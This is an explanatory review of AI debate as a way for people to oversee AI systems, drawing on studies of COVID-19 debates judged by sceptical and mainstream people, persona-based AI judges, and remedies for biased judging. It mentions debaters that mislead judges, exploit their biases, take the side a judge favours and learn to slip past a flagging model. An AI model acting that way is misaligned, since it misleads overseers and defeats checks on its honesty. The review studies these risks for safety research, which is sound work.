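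Comparing a model that has personal details with one that does not would miss this kind of learning, because the debater would already appeal to the group when arguing with anyone. Researchers could look for it by training one copy of a debater with judges who support gun control and another with judges who oppose it, using the same facts and positions, and then swapping the judges. If each copy won more often with the kind of judge it had trained with, it would have learned to appeal to that group.

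## What happens when people with strong beliefs judge AI debates?

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman and colleagues (2025) asked Americans with mainstream or sceptical views about COVID-19 to judge AI debates about the disease. The judges were right 63.2 per cent of the time before the debates and 70.1 per cent afterwards, and sceptics ended up about as accurate as mainstream judges. This appears to be the most direct evidence on how people with strong beliefs judge AI debates. It is weaker evidence about identity-protective cognition, because the main results pool claims that suited a judge's group with claims that did not.

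### What earlier debates suggested

Debates between people gave some reason to expect that judges' beliefs would sway their verdicts on AI debates. In *Exploring the Role of Prior Beliefs for Argument Persuasion*, Durmus and Cardie (2018) studied an online forum where users debated each other and other users voted on the result. Voters' political and religious ideology predicted whom they would find convincing better than the debaters' language did. But debates about politics and religion are often about values as well as facts, so a voter may side with the debater who shares her values without misreading any evidence.

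Experiments on AI debate had mostly avoided such subjects. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) used reading-comprehension questions. People answered 60 per cent correctly without help, 78 per cent after consultancy and 88 per cent after debate. The researchers also made the debaters more persuasive, for example by generating several arguments and keeping the one most likely to win the judge's approval. This helped debaters defending the correct answer more than those defending the wrong one.

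That result is encouraging for anyone worried that debaters who learn to win will also learn to mislead. However, as with Michael and colleagues' stories, none of the judges belonged to a group with a position on the answers. In the COVID-19 experiment, many judges had already taken a side on the subject.

### How the COVID-19 experiment worked

Rahman and colleagues surveyed 650 people in the United States through Prolific, an online recruitment platform. They counted people as sceptical if they believed that the virus was man-made and that vaccines and masks did not work. After removing people whose answers were unclear, inconsistent or rushed, they kept 34 sceptics and 34 people with mainstream views.

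These 68 people first judged 448 consultancies. The researchers then invited 51 of them back to judge 448 debates. The AI model GPT-4o played every consultant and debater, and each session followed the same steps:

1. The judge read a claim, said whether it was true or false, and gave a confidence rating from 0 to 100.
2. GPT-4o argued for three rounds, and the judge wrote a response in each round. In debates, the rounds were opening arguments, rebuttals and closing arguments.
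3. The judge answered again, gave a new confidence rating and explained the decision.

One claim was that hydroxychloroquine consistently helps hospital patients with COVID-19. Another was that infected people without symptoms may carry as much virus as people who feel ill. The researchers balanced true and false claims. They gave GPT-4o both reliable articles and misinformation from the web, so that the false side had something to cite. The judges could not read these sources.

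### Accuracy and confidence

The table shows the judges' accuracy and Brier scores. A Brier score is the average squared difference between the probability a judge gives and what turns out to be true, so lower is better. A judge who is 90 per cent sure scores 0.01 if she is right and 0.81 if she is wrong. A judge who always says 50 per cent scores 0.25.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, debate | 63.2% | 70.1% |
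| Accuracy, consultancy | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Brier score, debate | 0.272 | 0.231 |
| Brier score, consultancy | 0.266 | 0.335 |

Before hearing any arguments, the judges were so overconfident that they would have scored better by always saying 50 per cent, which gives a score of 0.25 (lower is better). Debate improved their scores to slightly below 0.25, while consultancy made them much worse. After consultancy, judges were often very sure of wrong answers, so a developer who gave more weight to confident verdicts would have made matters worse.

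Some judges changed a wrong answer to a right one, and others did the reverse. Rahman and colleagues report that debate reduced the changes from right to wrong. On net, judges had about 31 more correct answers out of 448 after debate than before it, and about six fewer after consultancy.

The published abstract also covers climate change, and reports that debate had a 4 to 10 per cent advantage over consultancy across the two subjects. The advantage on COVID-19 was about 10 points, so the lower figure presumably comes from climate claims. But according to an appendix in at least one version of the paper, only AI models judged the climate claims, so the COVID-19 results are safer evidence about human judges.

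### Was debate really better than consultancy?

The 10-point advantage may overstate the benefit of debate, because Rahman and colleagues did not randomly assign judges to the two procedures. Everyone judged consultancies first. The 51 people who went on to judge debates had already practised, and the researchers had chosen them for their thoughtful engagement and well-explained reasoning.

These judges did not seem to know much more about COVID-19, since their accuracy before the debates was only about two points higher than accuracy before the consultancies. But they may have been better at weighing arguments. A member of Michael and colleagues' team commented that more careful judges could easily have avoided many of the errors in the team's debates about stories, but that this did not seem true of the errors in consultancies. If the same holds for COVID-19, choosing careful judges would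 have helped debate more than it would have helped consultancy.

The rise from 63.2 to 70.1 per cent does not depend on this comparison. Having a second chance to think probably does not fully explain it, because judges had the same chance in consultancies and did not improve. But these judges were fairly careful people, and others might gain less from debate.

Comparing verdicts with the judge's own first answer is also a useful check, because arguments do not always help. In an experiment with AI judges, Elasky and Nakasako found no meaningful difference in accuracy between debate and consultancy on coding problems and abstract puzzles. When they showed the judge only the proposed answers, without any arguments, accuracy stayed the same or improved in nearly every condition. Hearing the arguments did help in the COVID-19 debates.

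Debate helped much less in the COVID-19 experiment than in the reading-comprehension experiment, where accuracy was 28 points higher with debate than without it. Strong beliefs could explain some of the difference, but so could the type of material. Most questions about what happens in a text can be answered from the text itself. In the COVID-19 debates, each side could cite a different web page, and the judge could not check either page.

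### Did sceptics gain less?

Debate's advantage over consultancy was 15.2 points among mainstream judges, which was statistically significant, and 4.7 points among sceptics, which was not. These two results alone do not show that debate's advantage differs between the groups. When Rahman and colleagues tested the difference directly, the evidence for it was weak (*p* = 0.13).

The larger gain among mainstream judges also did not come from doing much better in debates. Rahman and colleagues' results imply roughly these levels of accuracy:

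| | After consultancy | After debate |
|---|---|---|
| Mainstream judges | 56% | 71% |
| Sceptical judges | 64% | 69% |

Mainstream judges had more to gain from debate because they had done worse with a single consultant. Rahman and colleagues suggest that these judges benefited from hearing competing evidence and counterarguments. Alternatively, they may have trusted an AI system's answers more readily, while sceptics may have been harder to persuade of anything. Distrust would protect sceptics from a consultant who was wrong, but it would also make them ignore one who was right. The difference between the groups after consultancy was uncertain (*p* = 0.11) and may be due to chance.

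After debate, the groups differed very little. The odds of a correct answer were 1.10 times as high for mainstream judges as for the other group, but the confidence interval (0.71 to 1.71) still allows for a gap of about ten percentage points in either direction.

### Why equal accuracy does not rule out bias

Two groups can be equally accurate overall and still both be biased. Suppose sceptics are right about 85 per cent of the claims whose correct answers suit them and 55 per cent of the claims whose correct answers do not. If there are equal numbers of each, their overall accuracy is 70 per cent. Mainstream judges could show the opposite bias and also score 70 per cent. To detect these biases, researchers would have to record whether each claim's correct answer suits each judge and compare accuracy on the two kinds of claim.

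Labelling the claims would be difficult. The hydroxychloroquine claim is fairly clear, because the drug had become a political cause and a sceptic might want it to work. But probably few people had a group loyalty at stake in whether flying helped bats evolve protection against viruses, or whether men produce more antibodies than women.

Other claims could suit either side. One was that homemade cloth masks block aerosols less well than surgical masks. A sceptic might welcome this as a criticism of masks, or dislike it because it implies that surgical masks work. Rahman and colleagues looked for claims on which people's beliefs might affect their first answers, and used GPT-4o to match the claims to the survey questions each judge had answered. This made the claims relevant to a judge's beliefs, but didn't establish which answer she would prefer.

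The survey also measured what people believed but not what they would lose by changing their minds. It recorded their politics, but a person can doubt vaccines without belonging to a group that expects her to. A vaccine sceptic who resists good evidence may be protecting her place in a group, or she may have a strong prior belief.

The true-or-false verdicts make these explanations harder to separate. A judge with a strong prior belief can give the evidence its full weight, as Rita did in Kahan's climate example, and still give the same wrong verdict as a judge who ignored it. The confidence ratings could help distinguish the two judges, particularly if researchers knew how strong the evidence in each debate was.

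COVID-19 may not be a good test of identity-protective cognition, since Maguire and colleagues found no partisan difference in how accurately Americans read tables on the topic. Debate may have worked well with sceptics partly because many of the claims gave them no strong reason to resist. It may also have worked well because the researchers selected judges who wrote thoughtful responses, which could have excluded the most stubborn sceptics.

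### What the debaters argued

Two AI models, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, checked the arguments for persuasion strategies. The table gives the percentage of claims on which both models detected a strategy. For consultancy, the first number is for consultants defending the wrong answer and the second for those defending the right one.

| Strategy | Sceptics, consultancy | Sceptics, debate | Mainstream, consultancy | Mainstream, debate |
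|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conflicting evidence | 43 / 52 | 67 | 48 / 56 | 67 |
| Alternative explanations | 30 / 29 | 23 | 35 / 25 | 27 |
| Critical thinking | 20 / 15 | 25 | 23 / 15 | 28 |
| Pointing out inconsistencies or fallacies | 1 / 3 | 7 | 2 / 0 | 8 |
| Warning of harm | 6 / 3 | 5 | 10 / 5 | 3 |

Debaters relied more than consultants on conflicting evidence and on exposing faulty reasoning, as expected when they have an opponent to answer. They rarely told stories, built rapport or appealed to empathy. This fits the one-to-one persuasion experiments, in which facts worked better than appeals to the listener's values.

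The debaters used nearly the same strategies with both groups of judges. This is weak evidence about whether debaters would exploit a judge's identity if they could, because Rahman and colleagues did not tell GPT-4o what the human judges believed. GPT-4o could learn about the judges only from the responses they wrote during the session.

GPT-4o had also not been trained on the judges' verdicts, although its instructions as a consultant prioritized winning over complete honesty. The experiment therefore shows how these judges responded to arguments from an ordinary model that had not been trained to win.

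### AI judges with human beliefs

Testing every debater on people would be slow and expensive, so developers may want to use AI models that imitate biased judges instead. Rahman and colleagues gave GPT-4o the persona of each human judge, including age, education, religion, politics and answers to 13 questions about COVID-19. GPT-4o then judged debates on the same claims as the human judges.

| Judge | Accuracy after debate |
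|---|---|
| GPT-4o with a persona known to the debaters | 78.5% |
| GPT-4o with a persona hidden from the debaters | 77.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, no persona | 70.7% |
| People | 70.1% |
| GPT-4o, no persona | 69.8% |

Rahman and colleagues see this as a sign that models with personas could help supervise advanced AI systems. But if the personas are meant to imitate people, their accuracy, eight points higher than people's, is a reason to doubt the imitation. It is also odd that GPT-4o judged COVID-19 claims better when half of its personas held sceptical views about COVID-19.

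The wording of the prompts may also have affected accuracy. In the consultancy version, judges given a persona were instructed to count evidence as verified only if it came with a source address. Judges without a persona were instructed to consider the sources, but had no such rule. If the debate prompts differed in the same way, the stricter rule could have improved accuracy, regardless of the persona's effect.

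A better test of imitation is whether the model gives the same verdict as the person. In debates, GPT-4o agreed with the human judges 66.1 per cent of the time with personas and 67.9 per cent without them. Some of this agreement comes simply from both being right. If a person is right 70.1 per cent of the time, a model is right 77.3 per cent of the time and their mistakes are unrelated, they will agree on:

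0.701 × 0.773 + 0.299 × 0.227 = 0.61

The persona judges therefore agreed with people only about five points more often than their accuracy alone would produce. For GPT-4o without a persona, accuracy alone would produce 58 per cent agreement, and its actual agreement was about ten points higher. The personas made the model more accurate after debate but no better at reproducing the mistakes of particular people. They were more useful in consultancies, where they raised agreement from 52.2 to 64.7 per cent.

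Giving a language model a persona can also produce something that looks like identity-protective cognition. *Persona-Assigned Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Motivated Reasoning* (2025) gave eight models political and demographic personas and tested them on tasks from human experiments. Models with personas were up to 9 per cent worse at telling true headlines from false ones. Models with political personas were up to 90 per cent more likely to judge numerical evidence about gun control correctly when the correct answer agreed with the persona's politics. Instructions meant to reduce the bias mostly failed.

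That bias is probably larger than most people's. For example, if a judge is right about unwelcome figures 40 per cent of the time, being 90 per cent more likely to succeed with welcome ones means being right about those 76 per cent of the time. That is a gap of 36 points, while Stagnaro and colleagues found a gap of 9.3 points among people. The 90 per cent figure is the most extreme result and typical gaps were smaller, but it shows how far a model can exaggerate the bias. Because Kahan and colleagues' handgun experiment is famous, models may also have learned from accounts of it how a partisan is supposed to answer.

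Persona judges were more accurate than the people they imitated on COVID-19 claims, but some were probably more partisan than real voters on gun control. They could still be useful for cheap early tests, such as checking whether a debater changes its arguments when the judge's politics change. But a developer who used them to estimate how often people would choose the wrong answer might get a figure that was much too low or much too high.

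### When debaters know the judge's views

Letting the debaters see the judge's persona barely changed the AI judges' accuracy on COVID-19, which was 78.5 per cent with this information and 77.3 per cent without it. Both debaters saw the persona, so any advantage from using it may have cancelled out. Each debater also had to defend an assigned answer and could not simply agree with the judge.

*AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) removed that restriction. The researchers asked models for their positions on subjective questions. They then described a judge whose persona conflicted with a model's position and let the model choose which side to defend. The models tended to choose the judge's side over their stated position, although nobody had trained them on that judge's verdicts.

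A judge's strong beliefs are a particular problem when debaters choose their own answers, because both may choose the one the judge already favours. Assigning sides guarantees that the debaters disagree, but one of them then has to defend an answer it would not otherwise have given.

In the same experiments, models were more persuasive when they defended the position they had originally chosen. If models' own positions are usually correct, this would give the truth some advantage. In pairwise comparisons, however, arguments that went against a model's original position received higher quality ratings. The questions were subjective, so the results cannot show whether either tendency would lead judges to more correct verdicts.

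The second debater also had a significant advantage when the models took turns. In the COVID-19 experiments, GPT-4o's accuracy as a judge depended on whether the debater with the correct answer spoke first. Researchers who want to measure the effect of a judge's beliefs therefore need to run each debate in both orders or have the debaters submit their arguments simultaneously. Otherwise, they could mistake an advantage from speaking second for an advantage from agreeing with the judge.

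## What makes judges less exposed?

The COVID-19 experiment selected careful judges but did not test ways to make them less biased. Experiments with tables of figures have tested some, and the best-supported so far is to do the arithmetic for the judge.

### Doing the arithmetic

Gustafsson, Lindholm and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming ideology-consistent biases*, gave some British adults the skin cream problem and others a fictional study of German towns, some of which had adopted more generous rules on Muslim prayer rooms. The second group had to say whether the figures showed that these rules increased or decreased support for Islamic extremism. The researchers compared people with high and low scores on right-wing authoritarianism, a questionnaire measure of conservative, traditionalist and authoritarian attitudes. High scorers tended to do better when the figures linked the rules to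 more support for extremism, and low scorers when the figures linked them to less.

Every participant saw the same problem twice, first with only the counts. In the first experiment (974 people), they also got a written explanation of the calculation and its results the second time. For example, support for extremism had grown in 181 of the 242 towns with generous rules (75 per cent) and in 87 of the 104 other towns (84 per cent). In the second experiment (1,004 people), the table showed the percentages beside the counts the second time.

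The next table shows the percentage of correct answers on the prayer room problem, averaged over high and low scorers. The figures for the written explanation follow from the averages that Gustafsson and colleagues report. The gaps are calculated before rounding.

| | Answer concordant | Answer discordant | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment, counts only | 62 | 41 | 21 |
| First experiment, written explanation | 66 | 54 | 11 |
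| Second experiment, counts only | 65 | 39 | 26 |
| Second experiment, percentages in the table | 75 | 68 | 8 |

Gustafsson and colleagues conclude that the percentages reduced the bias substantially and the explanation reduced it only slightly, and they suspect that many people skipped the explanation because it was long. The difference between the two remedies is less clear in the averages, because the gap also shrank by about half after the explanation, although that change was not statistically significant. Each combination of group and version had only about 40 people, so any of these gaps could be off by about 15 points. Practice may also account for some of the improvement, since no group saw the problem twice without help.

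The percentages raised high scorers' accuracy from 31 to 62 per cent when the answer was unwelcome, and left it at 64 per cent when the answer was welcome.

This seems to conflict with Baker and colleagues, who found that the bias persisted with easier tables. Gustafsson and colleagues point out that although the counts in those tables were clearer, people still had to realise that they should compare rates and then calculate them. That probably explains only part of the difference, because a crude comparison of two counts would have been enough in Baker and colleagues' tables. A reader who sees 75 per cent beside 84 per cent also has less opportunity to favour some other comparison.

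Making data easier to read can improve accuracy without reducing bias. Yu and Opfer (2024), in *Cognitive support for political partisans' understanding of policy data*, gave 1,000 American adults the handgun or skin cream problem, either as a table or as two number lines. Each line stood for one group of cities or patients. The lines were the same length, with the share of decreases in green and the share of increases in red, so people could compare the rates by eye. On the first problem they saw, 56 per cent of people were right with the lines and 43 per cent with the table. The odds of a correct answer rose by 75 per cent, which the paper's abstract wrongly describes as 75 per cent greater accuracy.

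The lines helped about equally whether or not the answer suited people's politics, so they did not narrow the gap. 44 per cent of people were still wrong, which left plenty of room for bias. The sample was also poorly suited to detecting identity effects, because participants' politics were only weakly related to their opinions on gun control (*r* = 0.24).

In an AI debate, an honest debater can supply the relevant percentages, but a dishonest one can supply misleading ones. In the version of the numeracy experiment's table that counts against handgun bans, crime fell in 223 of 298 cities with a ban and 107 of 128 cities without one. Alice could truthfully say that 68 per cent of the cities where crime fell had a ban. This sounds like good evidence for bans until Bob adds that 70 per cent of all the cities in the study had one.

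Developers could make this trick harder by having software calculate the same rate for both groups whenever a debater cites a table, and show both rates beside the claim. The judge then wouldn't have to trust either debater's choice of comparison. But the software can't check whether the two sets of cities were comparable, or whether Alice passed over five other studies to find this one.

### Mixing the panel

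Some bias will probably remain even with better presentation, but a panel drawn from both sides can cancel part of it. Suppose judges are right 70 per cent of the time when the correct answer suits their side and 45 per cent when it does not, that they vote independently, and that a coin toss decides ties. The table shows how often each panel would reach the right verdict on handgun bans.

| Panel | Truth suits supporters of gun control | Truth suits opponents |
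|---|---|---|
| 4 supporters | 78% | 43% |
| 2 supporters, 2 opponents | 61% | 61% |
| 20 supporters | 97% | 33% |
| 10 supporters, 10 opponents | 76% | 76% |

With four judges, mixing barely changes average accuracy, which is about 61 per cent for both panels. The like-minded panel is right 78 per cent of the time when the truth suits its members and 43 per cent when it doesn't. So a debater who tells the four supporters a falsehood they want to hear wins 57 per cent of the time, and training would reward the falsehood. With the mixed panel, the truth wins more often than not, whichever side it suits. The larger mixed panel is also more accurate on average than the larger like-minded one.

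All the judges should see the same debate. If each judge had a private debate, a debater could flatter supporters in one and opponents in another. In a shared debate, a remark that wins over half of the panel may annoy the other half.

Mixing judges who like the truth with judges who don't works only if the average judge is right more than half the time. In Gustafsson and colleagues' second experiment, participants who saw a table of counts alone were right 52 per cent of the time, averaged across welcome and unwelcome answers. With that table, a panel of ten judges who liked the truth and ten who did not would be right about 57 per cent of the time. With percentages in the table, the same panel would be right about 98 per cent of the time. These figures assume that the judges' errors are independent, which is optimistic when they have all read the same arguments, but they show why developers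 should improve the presentation before they enlarge the panel.

An evenly split panel also cancels out bias only if the two sides are equally biased. In the same experiment, the gap for the counts-only table was 33 points among high scorers and 19 among low scorers. The average judge on an evenly split panel would have been right 56 per cent of the time when the figures linked prayer rooms to more extremism, but only 48 per cent when they linked prayer rooms to less.

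Mixing judges from both political sides cannot correct errors that both sides make. In Maguire and colleagues' experiment, for example, Democrats and Republicans both misread the figures on coughs. Balancing left and right also doesn't help if judges are divided along some other line, as Swedes were when they judged figures on refugees.

### Paying for accuracy

Paying judges for correct answers might make them care more about the truth. *The effect of incentives on motivated numeracy amidst COVID-19* (Chung, Govindan and Pechenkina, 2022) tested this with 3,050 American adults in May 2021. Participants read a table on whether COVID-19 cases were more likely to rise or fall in cities with mask mandates. Two thirds of them were told before they saw the table that they would get $1 for a correct answer.

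Accuracy was 42 per cent with or without the dollar. Among unpaid participants, politics had roughly the effect that Stagnaro and colleagues found. People for whom the answer was moderately concordant with their politics were about 9 points more accurate than people for whom it was equally discordant.

Payment may still have reduced the bias a little. The estimated gap fell from 4 points to about zero among less numerate people and from 15 to 9 among more numerate people, but both changes could be due to chance. In an unplanned analysis, payment appeared to reduce bias among conservatives and less numerate liberals but increase it among more numerate liberals. With so many subgroups to compare, some differences like these will appear by chance.

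Payment has worked better on other tasks. Chung and colleagues cite Bullock and colleagues (2015), who found that paying for accuracy reduced partisan bias in answers to factual questions about politics. A larger share of the errors on those questions may be misreporting, which payment can discourage, rather than misreading, which it cannot correct. Chung and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment in which people learned of the reward only after they had seen the figures, so it could affect only what they reported. Bias fell among opponents of carrying concealed handguns but not among supporters, which suggests that misreporting explains only some of the errors.

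A result from outside politics is consistent with this. *Can cognitive discovery be incentivized with money?* (Osborn Popp, Newell and colleagues, 2025) found in five experiments that payment did not help people discover the rule behind a set of categories. In a sixth experiment, where people only had to recognise categories rather than learn them, payment had a large effect. For someone who does not know the method, comparing rates in a table is more like discovering the rule. If so, payment should be more useful once a debater or the software has supplied the right comparison, because the judge then mainly has to report it honestly.

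Developers can pay for accuracy only on questions whose answers they know. They could mix these questions in with the ones they need judged, without telling judges which are which. Paying judges to agree would be easier to arrange, but on a like-minded panel it would reward shared errors.

Chung and colleagues' data also hint that doing some neutral arithmetic beforehand may put people in a more careful frame of mind. The political bias appeared only among people who took the numeracy test after the table, not among those who took it first. An arithmetic warm-up would be as easy to administer as self-affirmation, but self-affirmation had little effect in larger tests, so the warm-up needs the same kind of large test before anyone relies on it.

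### Choosing judges by ability or temperament

Numeracy is the best-supported trait to select judges for, although selecting for it improves accuracy and not impartiality. Across all the problems in Gustafsson and colleagues' experiments, highly numerate people were right about 80 per cent of the time and the least numerate about 43 per cent. The highly numerate lost some of their advantage when the topic was political. Their accuracy fell from 89 per cent on skin cream to 68 per cent on prayer rooms in the first experiment, and from 85 to 75 per cent in the second. But they did not lean further towards their own side than other people did.

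There is weaker support for selecting judges by temperament. *Science Curiosity and Political Information Processing* (Kahan, Landrum et al., 2017) reported evidence that science curiosity, the inclination to seek out scientific information for pleasure, counteracts political bias. In its experiment, people chose which of two news stories about climate change to read, and the more curious tended to pick the story that promised surprising evidence, even when it went against their politics. But a judge of AI debate has to hear both sides whatever she would choose to read, so curiosity would help her only if it also changed how she weighs what she hears.

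A high score for actively open-minded thinking, a disposition to look for evidence against one's own views and take it seriously, does not guarantee agreement across party lines. In *A note on the perverse effects of actively open-minded thinking on climate-change polarization*, Kahan and Corbin (2016) found that Americans who scored higher on a standard measure of it were more divided over whether humans are causing climate change, though this result concerns beliefs and not the weighing of evidence. The usual measures also ask people to describe their own thinking, and a partisan may sincerely consider herself open-minded.

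Professional training seems to protect judgment mainly within the profession's own field, and not always there. When choosing judges for a debate about guns or immigration, developers would probably learn more from watching how candidates handle evidence than from their occupation or their answers to a personality questionnaire.

### Flagging arguments that exploit bias

Buhl and colleagues suggest letting debaters block claims. A further proposal would add a third AI model, trained on data from psychology experiments, to score how likely each claim is to exploit a known bias. The system would then withhold the riskiest claims, or show them with a warning and ask the judge to think again. Nobody appears to have tested this in a debate.

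False alarms could be a serious problem. Suppose a debate contains 20 claims, two of them manipulative, and the flagging model flags 80 per cent of manipulative claims and 20 per cent of honest ones. On average, it would flag 1.6 manipulative claims and 3.6 honest ones, so about seven in ten warnings would be wrong. Judges might learn to ignore the warnings, or remember only those about the side they oppose. If developers also trained the debaters against the flagging model, the debaters would learn which appeals it misses.

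### Testing judges with reversed evidence

Gustafsson and colleagues' design can test judges as well as remedies, because it measures how much a group's accuracy changes when the same evidence supports the other side. For AI debate, the evidence should be a whole exchange between practised debaters, not just a table.

The test needs a neutral topic for comparison. In the first experiment, people with high authoritarianism scores solved the skin cream problem 68 per cent of the time when the cream worked and 36 per cent when it made rashes worse. That 32-point gap is as large as many political gaps, though nobody's identity depends on a skin cream. They may have expected a cream to work. The gap did not recur in the second experiment, which is a reason to repeat any such test before acting on its result.

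If each judge answers one problem, developers need about 190 judges from a group for each version to estimate that group's gap to within 10 points. If a single judge answers 20 welcome and 20 unwelcome problems, her measured gap could easily be off by 30 points. Reversed evidence is therefore better for choosing between ways of presenting evidence, or for finding the topics on which a group is unreliable, than for rejecting individual judges.

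The wording of the question also matters. Gustafsson and colleagues asked what the figures showed, not whether prayer rooms affect extremism, so a strong prior belief didn't justify a wrong answer. Debate judges are usually asked whether a claim is true, and prior beliefs are relevant to that. Developers could ask judges both what the evidence shows and whether the conclusion is true. If a judge reads welcome and unwelcome evidence correctly but still doubts the unwelcome conclusion, more evidence may persuade her. If she misreads only the unwelcome evidence, the debater defending that conclusion first has to correct her reading.
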